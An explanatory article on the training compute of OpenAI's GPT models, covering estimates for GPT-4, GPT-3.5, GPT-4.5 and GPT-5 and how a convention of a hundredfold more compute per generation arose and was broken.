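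It is less clear whether GPT-4 was trained on enough text. For a model without experts trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues gives roughly 400 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens. GPT-4 had fewer active parameters than that and was trained on more tokens, but Patel and Wong say it should have had twice as many tokens and blame a shortage of good text. Their claim is more plausible if all of GPT-4's parameters are counted, since it was trained on only about 7 tokens for each. The rule comes from models without experts, so it doesn't establish which count to use.

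The cost of running the finished model was another reason to keep the number of active parameters low. A developer pays for training text once, but every active parameter adds arithmetic to every token the model writes for users. Patel and Wong estimate that a model using all its parameters for each token could have at most about 300 billion of them and still produce text at a comfortable speed on a standard server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips.

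### Predicting the loss before the run

OpenAI did disclose one substantial thing about GPT-4's training, which is that it knew roughly how the run would end. Runs of this size are too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company needed small experiments to be a reliable guide to the large one. It trained a series of smaller models by the same methods, measured their losses and fitted the curve

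L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute and b is negative, so that the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can know exactly what a person will write next. The law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted before GPT-3 had no such floor.

The smaller models were trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run started, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was accurate. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it could predict in advance.

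OpenAI's chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows the ratios between the models but no absolute figures. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the range at about ten orders of magnitude. Using the outside estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, the limit of 1/10,000 is 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about what GPT-2 took. OpenAI could therefore forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with no more compute than GPT-2.

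OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's abilities were more limited than its forecasts of loss. It used models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI reports that the predictions were good for most groups, but that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by how it turned out, models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

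### GPT-3.5, about halfway

OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In remarks from June 2023 that Thompson quotes, the company's leaders said that "a whole year of failed attempts to exceed it" had followed GPT-3 and that they had to rebuild all their training software. GPT-3.5 was the first test of the rebuilt system and of a new supercomputer that OpenAI had designed with Microsoft's cloud division. OpenAI found and fixed some bugs during that test, and the GPT-4 training run that followed was unusually stable. OpenAI introduced GPT-3.5 to the public in November 2022 as the model behind ChatGPT.

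Epoch AI estimates GPT-3.5's training compute at 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 8 times GPT-3's and an eighth of GPT-4's. That is almost exactly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, as the name suggests. The halfway position means little, however, because this estimate is also rated Speculative, and an error of a factor of 31 in either direction would put GPT-3.5 below GPT-3 or above GPT-4. The number of parameters is also uncertain. If it is 175 billion, the same as GPT-3, which is possible, the estimate implies about 2.5 trillion training tokens, and all the extra compute went into training on more text.

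Test scores support the order of the three models. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-3.5 70.0 percent and GPT-4 86.4 percent. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. Other tests showed little difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both got 4 out of 6 for writing on the Graduate Record Examination, and both ranked in the bottom 5 percent on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Better data and training methods also contributed to the gains, so the scores cannot be converted into compute.

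### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

Before GPT-4's release, a rumour spread that it would have 100 trillion parameters, more than 570 times as many as GPT-3. That figure is about 55 times the leaked total of 1.8 trillion and about 360 times the number of active parameters.

The rumoured 100 trillion parameters were implausible from the start, at least for a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Training such a model on only as much text as GPT-3 would have taken 6 × 10^14 × 3 × 10^11 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or more than two years on the cluster of 25,000 A100s. Training it on enough text would have been infeasible. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that even a model with 10 trillion parameters calls for 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP and 216 trillion tokens. Ten times the parameters need ten times the text, and so a hundred times the compute, which means 100 trillion parameters would call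 for 1.3 × 10^30 FLOP, about 4 million times as much as GPT-3. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2023 that a model with a trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train and one with 10 trillion about $30 billion. By the same scaling, one with 100 trillion would have cost $3 trillion.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations. In a remark quoted by Fortune, he complained that the hype came from people who expected artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as a human in all areas. He had earlier described the plan more accurately than the rumour did. According to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast posted on LessWrong before the release, Altman told a meetup that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use much more compute. The claim about size holds for the active parameters, though not for the total. He also said that GPT-4 would handle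 only text, but the finished model accepts images.

Unlike the rumour, which was too high, the forecast was too low. Its author assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100s running for one to six months, and estimated a median of 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times GPT-3's compute. The author also guessed that the model would have 175 billion parameters and be trained on 4 trillion tokens. If the leak is right, GPT-4 used nearly four times the forecast compute, mostly because it was trained on more than three times as many tokens.

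## How a hundredfold per generation became the convention, 2023 to 2024

Once GPT-4 existed, there were three steps between whole-number models to compare. The table below shows them and the total increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The central value for GPT-2 is 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, an Epoch AI estimate that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites. It is also the logarithmic midpoint between the compute used in a week of training on 32 chips and in a week on 32 boards of four chips each.

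| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-2 | 6 times | 23 times | 76 times |
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 82 times | 165 times | 330 times |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 26 times | 67 times | 140 times |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2,200 times | 11,000 times | 46,000 times |

The row for GPT-1 to GPT-2 also allows for utilisation of 20 to 60 percent in GPT-1's run. "A hundredfold" summarises the next two rows in round numbers. One central value is well above 100 and the other well below it, but they multiply to 11,000, so the average step was 105. Including GPT-1 lowers the average to 63 over three steps.

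That average is more certain than either step. GPT-3's compute is known, so the uncertainty in the step up to GPT-3 comes from the estimate for GPT-2, and the uncertainty in the next step comes from the estimate for GPT-4. If the errors in those two estimates are independent, the total increase probably lies between 3,400 and 30,000 times, an average of 58 to 175 times per step. That range is narrower than the range for either step alone. How the total divides between the steps is much less certain. If GPT-2 and GPT-4 both took twice as much compute as the central estimates, the total increase would still be 11,000 times, but the steps would be 82 and 134 times, and the step to GPT-4 would be the larger one.

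### From parameters to compute

People first noticed a hundredfold increase in parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, compares GPT-3 with GPT-2 by parameters and by gigabytes of text. Several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models. One compared their scale to that of particle accelerators, which also need many people from different disciplines. Some researchers therefore expected further large jumps early on, but they hadn't yet put a figure on the compute.

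In 2023, Anthropic put the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about 250 times, and guessed that the best models of 2023 used 50 times as much as GPT-3. The first figure deserves some weight because some of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. It implies about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, close to the 1.2 × 10^21 that follows if OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 250,000 updates, the default in the scaling study by Kaplan and colleagues. The central value of 165 in the table may therefore be too low. The second figure is weaker evidence about GPT-4, since Anthropic did not name the models it had in mind.

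The product of Anthropic's figures is 12,500, close to the 11,000 in the table. But nobody would have inferred a rule of a hundredfold per generation from them, because one step is five times as large as the other.

### Counting orders of magnitude

The version that spread came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*, his series about the future of AI. Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, so a threefold increase is half of one and a hundredfold increase is two. He describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 as a child in elementary school and GPT-4 as a smart high-school student, though he admits that the comparison is highly imperfect. It makes the pattern easy to remember because each new model number corresponds to one more stage of schooling and an increase of about two orders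 of magnitude.

The essay's compute figures, which Aschenbrenner attributes to Epoch AI, are about 4 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 for GPT-4. By these figures, compute grew about 75 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and 27 to 133 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner rounds these increases to "~2" and "~1.5–2" orders of magnitude and adds them to get a total increase of 3,000 to 10,000 times. The unrounded FLOP figures give 2,000 to 10,000 times.

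Epoch AI's figure for GPT-2's training compute was unsettled. The estimate in its database in 2023 was 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, Aschenbrenner used 4 × 10^21 in 2024, and the value cited in 2025 was 1.9 × 10^21. GPT-3's training compute was 116, 79 and 165 times these figures, respectively. All three ratios round to two orders of magnitude, which helps explain why the hundredfold convention lasted even though the estimates varied by a factor of two.

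Aschenbrenner's essay predicts another jump the size of GPT-2 to GPT-4 by the end of 2027, and loosely calls the result GPT-6. He thought a hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 was very likely and a thousandfold increase plausible, both far less than the 10,000 times that readers might infer from the convention of a hundredfold per number. He expected the rest of the jump to come from better algorithms, worth about another hundredfold in effective compute, and from what he called "unhobbling", such as giving models tools and letting them reason step by step. The headline figure of 100,000 times is therefore effective compute, and it requires the thousandfold increase in hardware, because a hundredfold from hardware and a hundredfold from algorithms make only 10,000.

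### The "GPT Next" slide

A few months later, in September 2024, Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI's Japanese business, spoke about a coming model labelled "GPT Next" at a conference of the telecoms company KDDI. He promised a hundredfold increase in performance, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024). OODA Loop's *OpenAI's lead Japan exec teases GPT Next, but what does it mean* describes a slide with a GPT-3 era in 2021, a GPT-4 era in 2023, GPT Next in 2024 and future models at an unspecified date in the 2020s.

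The reports do not show that this was a promise about compute, as many people took it to be. Nagasaki spoke in Japanese, and the English versions rely on translations of an article by the Japanese outlet ITmedia. In the automated translation that OODA Loop printed, the model was to evolve nearly a hundredfold based on past achievements, which could refer to almost anything. Telecomlive's *OpenAI Japan CEO opens up about GPT-Next*, a thin, second-hand report, attributes the expected gain to better architecture rather than vast computing resources.

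The slide also had a bar chart in which the bars for GPT-3 and GPT-4 were fairly close in height and the bar for GPT Next was far taller. Any series of equal multiples looks like this on a linear axis, so the chart would look the same whether or not the coming step was unusually large. Within days OpenAI told Mashable that the name was a placeholder and the graph only illustrative. The Decoder found this a bit naive, since Kevin Scott, chief technology officer of OpenAI's main partner, Microsoft, had shown a similar graphic in May, and an OpenAI researcher had placed a "GPT Next" well above GPT-4 at a conference in Paris the same month. Whatever the bars measured, OpenAI and Microsoft had encouraged people to expect a very large step.

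### Whether OpenAI had such a rule

Up to the end of 2024, the hundredfold increase per generation was an inference that outsiders drew from GPT-3's published figures and the GPT-4 leak. OpenAI does not seem to have published such a rule, but in 2025 people at the company twice described something very like it while explaining why they had numbered a new model 4.5.

The clearest record of the convention is *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview published the day GPT-4.5 was released. Asked why the model wasn't called GPT-5, Chen said that OpenAI tries to keep its names in line with the trend, and gave the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 as an example. He said that the improvement from an order of magnitude more compute can be predicted, and that "We find this model aligns with what 4.5 would be." If each half step in the numbering represents a tenfold increase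 in compute, a full generation represents a hundredfold increase.

But Chen described his order of magnitude as an improvement in the amount of compute "and in efficiency improvements". He could have meant ten times the compute with better algorithms on top, or a combined gain of ten times, in which case raw compute would grow by less than that. Outsiders who apply the convention to FLOP alone may be using a stricter rule than the company did.

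The other statement comes from *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), a video OpenAI released in April 2025 with Sam Altman and three members of the technical staff, Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam. One of them remarked that the company had more or less followed a convention in which each major GPT number is a hundredfold increment. Lockwood's notes on the video, *GPT 4.5*, record the remark without the speaker's name or the quantity that grows a hundredfold. The remark is good evidence that people inside OpenAI thought in these terms, though not of when they began to, and it isn't a commitment about later models.

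Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, gave the same rule in its most usable form in February 2025, when he wrote that each half step in the version number means roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He had tried GPT-4.5 before its release, and in notes quoted in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025), he put its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's. His rule covers only pretraining, so it is narrower than a rule about all training compute, but the difference hardly mattered for the older models, whose post-training used very little compute.

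By the autumn of 2025 the rule had become background knowledge. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) states in a footnote that OpenAI had historically scaled up training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number generation, and treats GPT-5 as the exception. Taken literally, this includes the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, but Epoch AI's own figure for GPT-2 implies an increase of only 23 times. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the rule more loosely, saying that earlier GPT releases were roughly two orders of magnitude "larger" than the ones before. That is true of compute from GPT-2 onwards but not of GPT-4's size, since GPT-4 had about ten times as many total parameters as GPT-3 and hardly any more active ones.

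### Why such a large multiple

There is a technical reason to reserve a new number for a big step. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, teaches the power law between compute and loss as a standard result, and under a power law equal multiples of compute bring equal proportional falls in the loss. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the falls are:

| Increase in compute | Fall in loss |
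|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 percent |
| 10 times | 11 percent |
| 100 times | 21 percent |
| 1,000 times | 29 percent |

Most users would probably not notice the effect of doubling training compute, and even a tenfold increase can be hard to see in ordinary use. In the notes that Willison quotes, Karpathy recalls a hackathon whose participants tried to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. They found some, but convincing ones were rare, although GPT-4 had used about eight times as much compute by Epoch AI's estimate. The simulated bar exam showed the difference more clearly. An increase of about tenfold was therefore visible to people who knew what to test, but a company that wants everyone to see the improvement needs a larger one.

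This argument supports a large multiple, but not 100 in particular. The power law is smooth, so a company could just as well have given a new number to every thirtyfold or every thousandfold increase. OpenAI's own publicity in 2025 used a smaller unit. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes the company as writing that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities". The figure of 100 came from the history of the models, and it helped that 100 is a round number.

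Each hundredfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by a smaller percentage as models improve. The curve that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 has a floor, and only the part of the loss above it shrinks by the same proportion each time. In a hypothetical case, a model has a loss of 2.0, half of it floor, and each hundredfold removes 21 percent of the rest. The first hundredfold brings the loss to 1.79, a fall of 10.5 percent, and the second brings it to 1.62, a fall of 9.3 percent. If each new whole version number is supposed to mark the same percentage improvement in prediction, it will eventually take more than a hundredfold increase to reach the next one. Users may not notice the shrinking percentages as smaller steps, because abilities do not follow the loss in any simple way.

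### Can two steps make a rule?

The statistical case for the convention is very weak. Suppose each step is drawn from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with unknown centre and width. Given only the steps of 165 and 67, the standard formula for predicting one more observation gives a 90 percent range from 0.8 to about 15,000. The range is this wide because two observations give very little information about how much the steps vary. Adding the step of 23 from GPT-1 to GPT-2 narrows the range to between 2 and 1,800, which is still useless as a forecast, and lowers the estimated centre to 63.

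The long-run trend in training compute is a reason to expect more compute each year, but not a hundredfold increase with each GPT generation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, and Aschenbrenner describes the rise from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as broadly a continuation of that trend. But the two models were released just over four years apart, and at 4.5 times a year compute would have grown by a factor of about 460 in that time, not the roughly 11,000 of the GPT models. They exceeded the trend because GPT-2 had used so little of the computing power already available, which allowed a jump that could not be repeated. Aschenbrenner makes this point about the step to GPT-3, which he calls an unusual overhang.

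The better defence of the convention is that it may have reflected OpenAI's policy. OpenAI chose how large a model to train and what to call it, so it could have aimed for a hundredfold increase per generation however few earlier models fit the pattern. Patel and Wong provided some evidence of this when they reported that OpenAI had wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3. The half steps are also close to the tenfold increase that the convention implies. GPT-3.5 used about 8 times as much compute as GPT-3, and GPT-4.5 about 10 times as much as GPT-4, though the figure for GPT-3.5 is little better than a guess.

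If it was a policy, though, OpenAI seems to have applied it after the fact. In September 2024, The Decoder described Orion, a model then under development, as the possible successor to GPT-4, and so perhaps the "GPT Next" of the slide. Fortune (2025) identifies Orion as the model OpenAI released as GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If so, the company trained the model first and then chose a number to match the result. This fits Chen's account, in which he describes checking where the finished model falls on the trend. Such a convention sets what a model must achieve to be called GPT-5, but it doesn't predict when that model will arrive or prevent a company from choosing names on other grounds.

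### What the convention implied for GPT-5 and GPT-6

Under the convention, GPT-5 would take 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25, and GPT-6 would take 2.1 × 10^29. Transformer uses 10^27 for GPT-5, which is the same calculation rounded down to a power of ten. Because GPT-4's compute is itself uncertain, Epoch AI's 90 percent range for that model would put GPT-5 anywhere from 8 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP, even if the factor of 100 were exact.

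Forecasts based on yearly growth reached the same amounts of compute without mentioning version numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used a growth rate of four times a year to project systems with roughly 100 times GPT-4's compute by the end of 2026 and around 10,000 times by the end of the decade. On that schedule, a GPT-5 as defined by the convention would arrive in 2026 and a GPT-6 around 2030.

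Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that training GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would take 800,000 H100s running for months, since an H100 is about three times as good as the A100s OpenAI used for GPT-4. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025. The same calculation gives 80 million H100s for GPT-6, and only better chips, longer runs or lower-precision arithmetic could reduce that number. Aschenbrenner estimated that a cluster for a hundredfold increase over GPT-4 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and that one for a thousandfold increase would cost more than $100 billion. If costs kept growing at that rate, a cluster for 10,000 times GPT-4's compute would cost more than $1 trillion.

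Text was the tighter limit. For a model without experts, the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues gives:

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's compute | 2.1 × 10^25 | 400 billion | 9 trillion |
| GPT-5 by the convention | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4 trillion | 90 trillion |
| GPT-6 by the convention | 2.1 × 10^29 | 40 trillion | 900 trillion |

Aschenbrenner estimates that Common Crawl contains about 30 trillion tokens of text after simple deduplication. Under the convention, GPT-5 would have needed three times that amount, or three passes through the same text. GPT-6 would need about 900 trillion tokens. According to research Aschenbrenner cites, repeated text loses nearly all its value after about 16 passes, which would provide only 480 trillion. Other sources would add to the supply, and a developer could also train a larger model on less text than the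 rule recommends, though less efficiently. But web text and bigger clusters alone could not have extended the convention to GPT-6.

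## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 leave the pattern, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. It took about ten times GPT-4's training compute, which is half a generation by the hundredfold convention, so its name fitted the convention. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took only a little over twice GPT-4's compute and about a quarter of GPT-4.5's, so its name did not fit. Epoch AI calls GPT-5 the odd one out because every earlier GPT model had taken more compute than its predecessor.

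### Ten times GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, but its staff have described the scale in similar terms. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz that the model sits at the "next order of magnitude". In OpenAI's video about the project, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump", according to Lockwood. Neither remark is a precise statement about compute. Chen's may include efficiency gains, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes on the video, gives the goal as a model 10 times smarter than GPT-4, which can't be measured. Karpathy's figure of ten times the pretraining compute is the clearest. Multiplying GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP by ten gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

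Chow and Gross-Whitaker (2025), in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, start from 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which puts GPT-4.5 at 2.5 × 10^26. They reach the GPT-4 figure in three ways, one of which is to multiply GPT-3's compute by 100, on the grounds that each generation takes a hundred times more. By 2025, people were therefore using the convention as evidence for compute estimates, although it was meant to summarise them.

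In *GPT-4.5: "Not a frontier model"?* (2025), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that GPT-4.5 has five times GPT-4's parameters and was trained on twice as much data, which would take ten times the compute. Lambert says this is a guess. His figures are also not quite consistent, because he puts the active parameters at about 200 billion for GPT-4 and 600 billion for GPT-4.5. Tripling the active parameters and doubling the data would take only six times the compute.

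The main differing estimate is in Epoch AI's list of very large models, which gives GPT-4.5 only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or three times GPT-4. Epoch AI inferred this from test scores, a method that can be off by a factor of 5. The tenfold figure is 3.3 times Epoch AI's estimate, so the two are compatible. Remarks by people who knew about the training run are better evidence than test scores.

A run of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 68,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Tootoonchian said that OpenAI did not have enough compute in one cluster and had to train across several. Training across clusters is difficult because the chips must keep combining their corrections to the parameters, and links between clusters are slower than links within one. The team began preparing about a year before the run, and the work took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Early on,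 hardware failed so often that the projected finish was two years away. When the engineers voted on the likely cause of several apparently unrelated faults, the fewest votes went to the actual cause of them all, a bug in a simple summation in the widely used software library PyTorch.

They also said that text had started to limit them more than chips did. This is consistent with the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, which calls for about 28 trillion tokens to train a model without experts at GPT-4.5's compute, nearly as much text as Common Crawl contains. A developer could not follow the rule much beyond that compute without repeating web text or finding other sources.

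### An attempt at GPT-5

Several reports indicate that OpenAI had hoped to call this model GPT-5. Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the GPT-5 project was code-named Orion and that each training run cost about half a billion dollars. According to extracts on Slashdot, a technology forum, Microsoft had expected the model around mid-2024, and OpenAI had made at least two large runs, which fell short of what its researchers wanted.

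Two former employees later told Fortune that Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5 (Nusca, 2025, *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot*). The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaks are unlikely*, summarising reporting by the technology news site The Information, gives the same account and adds that as late as June 2025 OpenAI considered none of the models it was developing good enough for the name. All of these sources are anonymous, but there are several and they agree. Lambert also points out that GPT-4.5's knowledge stops in 2023, which suggests that OpenAI finished training it long before the release.

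Chen did not deny that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the training. He told Kantrowitz that the company had done the same with GPT-4 and its other models, to examine and correct runs partway through.

Even so, Orion can't have been an attempt at a hundredfold increase in compute, because by Josh You's estimates that would have taken more chips than OpenAI had. OpenAI most likely planned a tenfold increase, hoped the result would be impressive enough to be called GPT-5, and settled for GPT-4.5, the number that the compute justified.

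### Whether GPT-4.5 disappointed

Altman warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 would not crush benchmarks. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) said in its headline that the model's capabilities already lagged competitors. OpenAI's safety documentation originally stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but the company removed the line the same day.

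The price of GPT-4.5 made matters worse. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, its standard model. GPT-4 had cost $30 and $60 at first, so GPT-4.5 was expensive mainly compared with the lower prices customers had since got used to.

Customers could also choose reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI had released its first, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the new model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5:

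| Test (percent) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15 |
| GPQA, hard science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge. But the cheap model was far ahead of GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on the better-known of the two coding tests. On the other coding test, GPT-4.5 did three times as well as the cheap model. Coding mattered commercially, and Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at it than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the popular name for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company. Epoch AI estimates that training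 Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4.5.

In OpenAI's comparisons, testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for 57 to 63 percent of queries, depending on the kind of query. But in Karpathy's public polls on writing samples, most people preferred GPT-4o.

Chow and Gross-Whitaker asked a narrower question: whether GPT-4.5 was as good as its pretraining compute should have made it. Comparing it with GPT-4o and the reasoning models wouldn't answer this, because those models gained much of their ability from better post-training. Chow and Gross-Whitaker instead used eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Training methods can't have improved much in so short a time, so differences between these models should mostly reflect compute. They fitted a line relating pretraining compute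 to benchmark scores, extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute, and found that GPT-4.5 was on or above the line.

They also tried starting from GPT-4's scores and adding the improvement that the line predicts for the extra compute, and the result was much the same. For this they assumed that training methods became four times as efficient in each of the two years between the models, so effective compute increased by a factor of 10 × 4 × 4 = 160.

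The comparison is good evidence against a collapse in returns, but it can't rule out a modest decline. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line has to be extrapolated to more than six times that compute, and GPT-4.5's place on it depends on an estimate. OpenAI and Meta also used different post-training, which can raise benchmark scores without better pretraining.

Epoch AI worked backward from GPT-4.5's scores to a compute estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, using only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. If GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, it performed like an efficient model trained with less than a third as much compute. So it may have been on trend by Llama 3's standard and below trend by a stricter one, although a gap of 3.3 times is within the method's error.

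Chen told Kantrowitz that OpenAI was seeing the same returns from scale as before. He presumably meant the pretraining loss, which OpenAI predicts in advance, but a model can match that prediction and still disappoint its users. Customers compared GPT-4.5 with the latest in a long series of improved models released since GPT-4. A month and a half after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its API.

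### GPT-5's compute

OpenAI published no compute figure for GPT-5 either. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and it thinks the true figure is probably below 10^26. The estimate includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not disclosed how much reinforcement learning it did, so Epoch AI assumed that it took between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as pretraining.

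Under that assumption, total training compute is 1.1 to 3 times pretraining compute. A total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies 1.7 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining, a range that includes Epoch AI's figures for both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI had built GPT-5 on GPT-4.5, the total would have been at least 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the estimate depends mainly on GPT-5 having a smaller base model than GPT-4.5.

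The evidence that GPT-5 has a smaller base model than GPT-4.5 is indirect. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford infers this from how fast GPT-5 answers, and suggests that the base is probably GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1. Speed alone isn't conclusive, because newer chips with more memory can run a large model faster. Wildeford also argues that OpenAI could not yet have pretrained a model with ten times GPT-4.5's compute, because the first phase of Stargate, OpenAI's new data-centre project, was not due to be finished until the end of 2025.

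The next table compares the estimates with GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and with the convention's target for GPT-5, 2.1 × 10^27.

| Model and basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, inferred from test scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.0 times | 3 percent |
| GPT-4.5, ten times GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10 times | 10 percent |
| GPT-5, Epoch AI's median | 5 × 10^25 | 2.4 times | 2.4 percent |
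| GPT-5, Epoch AI's probable ceiling | 1 × 10^26 | 4.8 times | 4.8 percent |

GPT-5's training compute fell short of the hundredfold convention by a factor of about 42. Under that convention, it would have been GPT-4.2, or GPT-4.3 at the probable upper limit of its compute. The shortfall remains across Epoch AI's range for GPT-4's compute, since the median estimate for GPT-5 is only 1.1 to 6 times as much.

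Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that GPT-5 did not deserve its name, and notes that many people took the modest step as a sign that AI was approaching its limits. By the hundredfold convention, Transformer is right about the name, but it doesn't follow that AI was approaching its limits, because OpenAI had not tried a hundredfold increase.

### How reasoning methods made a smaller model attractive

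In September 2025 Epoch AI published an explanation of why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch, post-training typically took only about a hundredth as much compute as pretraining until 2024. With the methods behind o1 and its successors, developers could gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pretraining compute. If a model cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling the post-training would add $4 million, compared with $400 million for tripling the pretraining.

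Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed roughly ten times less pretraining for the same performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by the new methods matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by the older methods. The total cost falls to about a ninth, from $202 million to $22 million. Post-training costs the same in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from better methods.

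None of these amounts is an estimate of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost a little under $500 million to train. It also warns that the tenfold saving rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. Reasoning methods help most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so the saving was probably much smaller for factual knowledge. Consistent with this, o3-mini scored 87.3 percent in competition mathematics and 15 percent on short factual questions.

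The saving explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments to get right, and each uses more compute on a larger model, because the model has to generate its attempts at every task. Pretraining a new, larger base model first would have added months.

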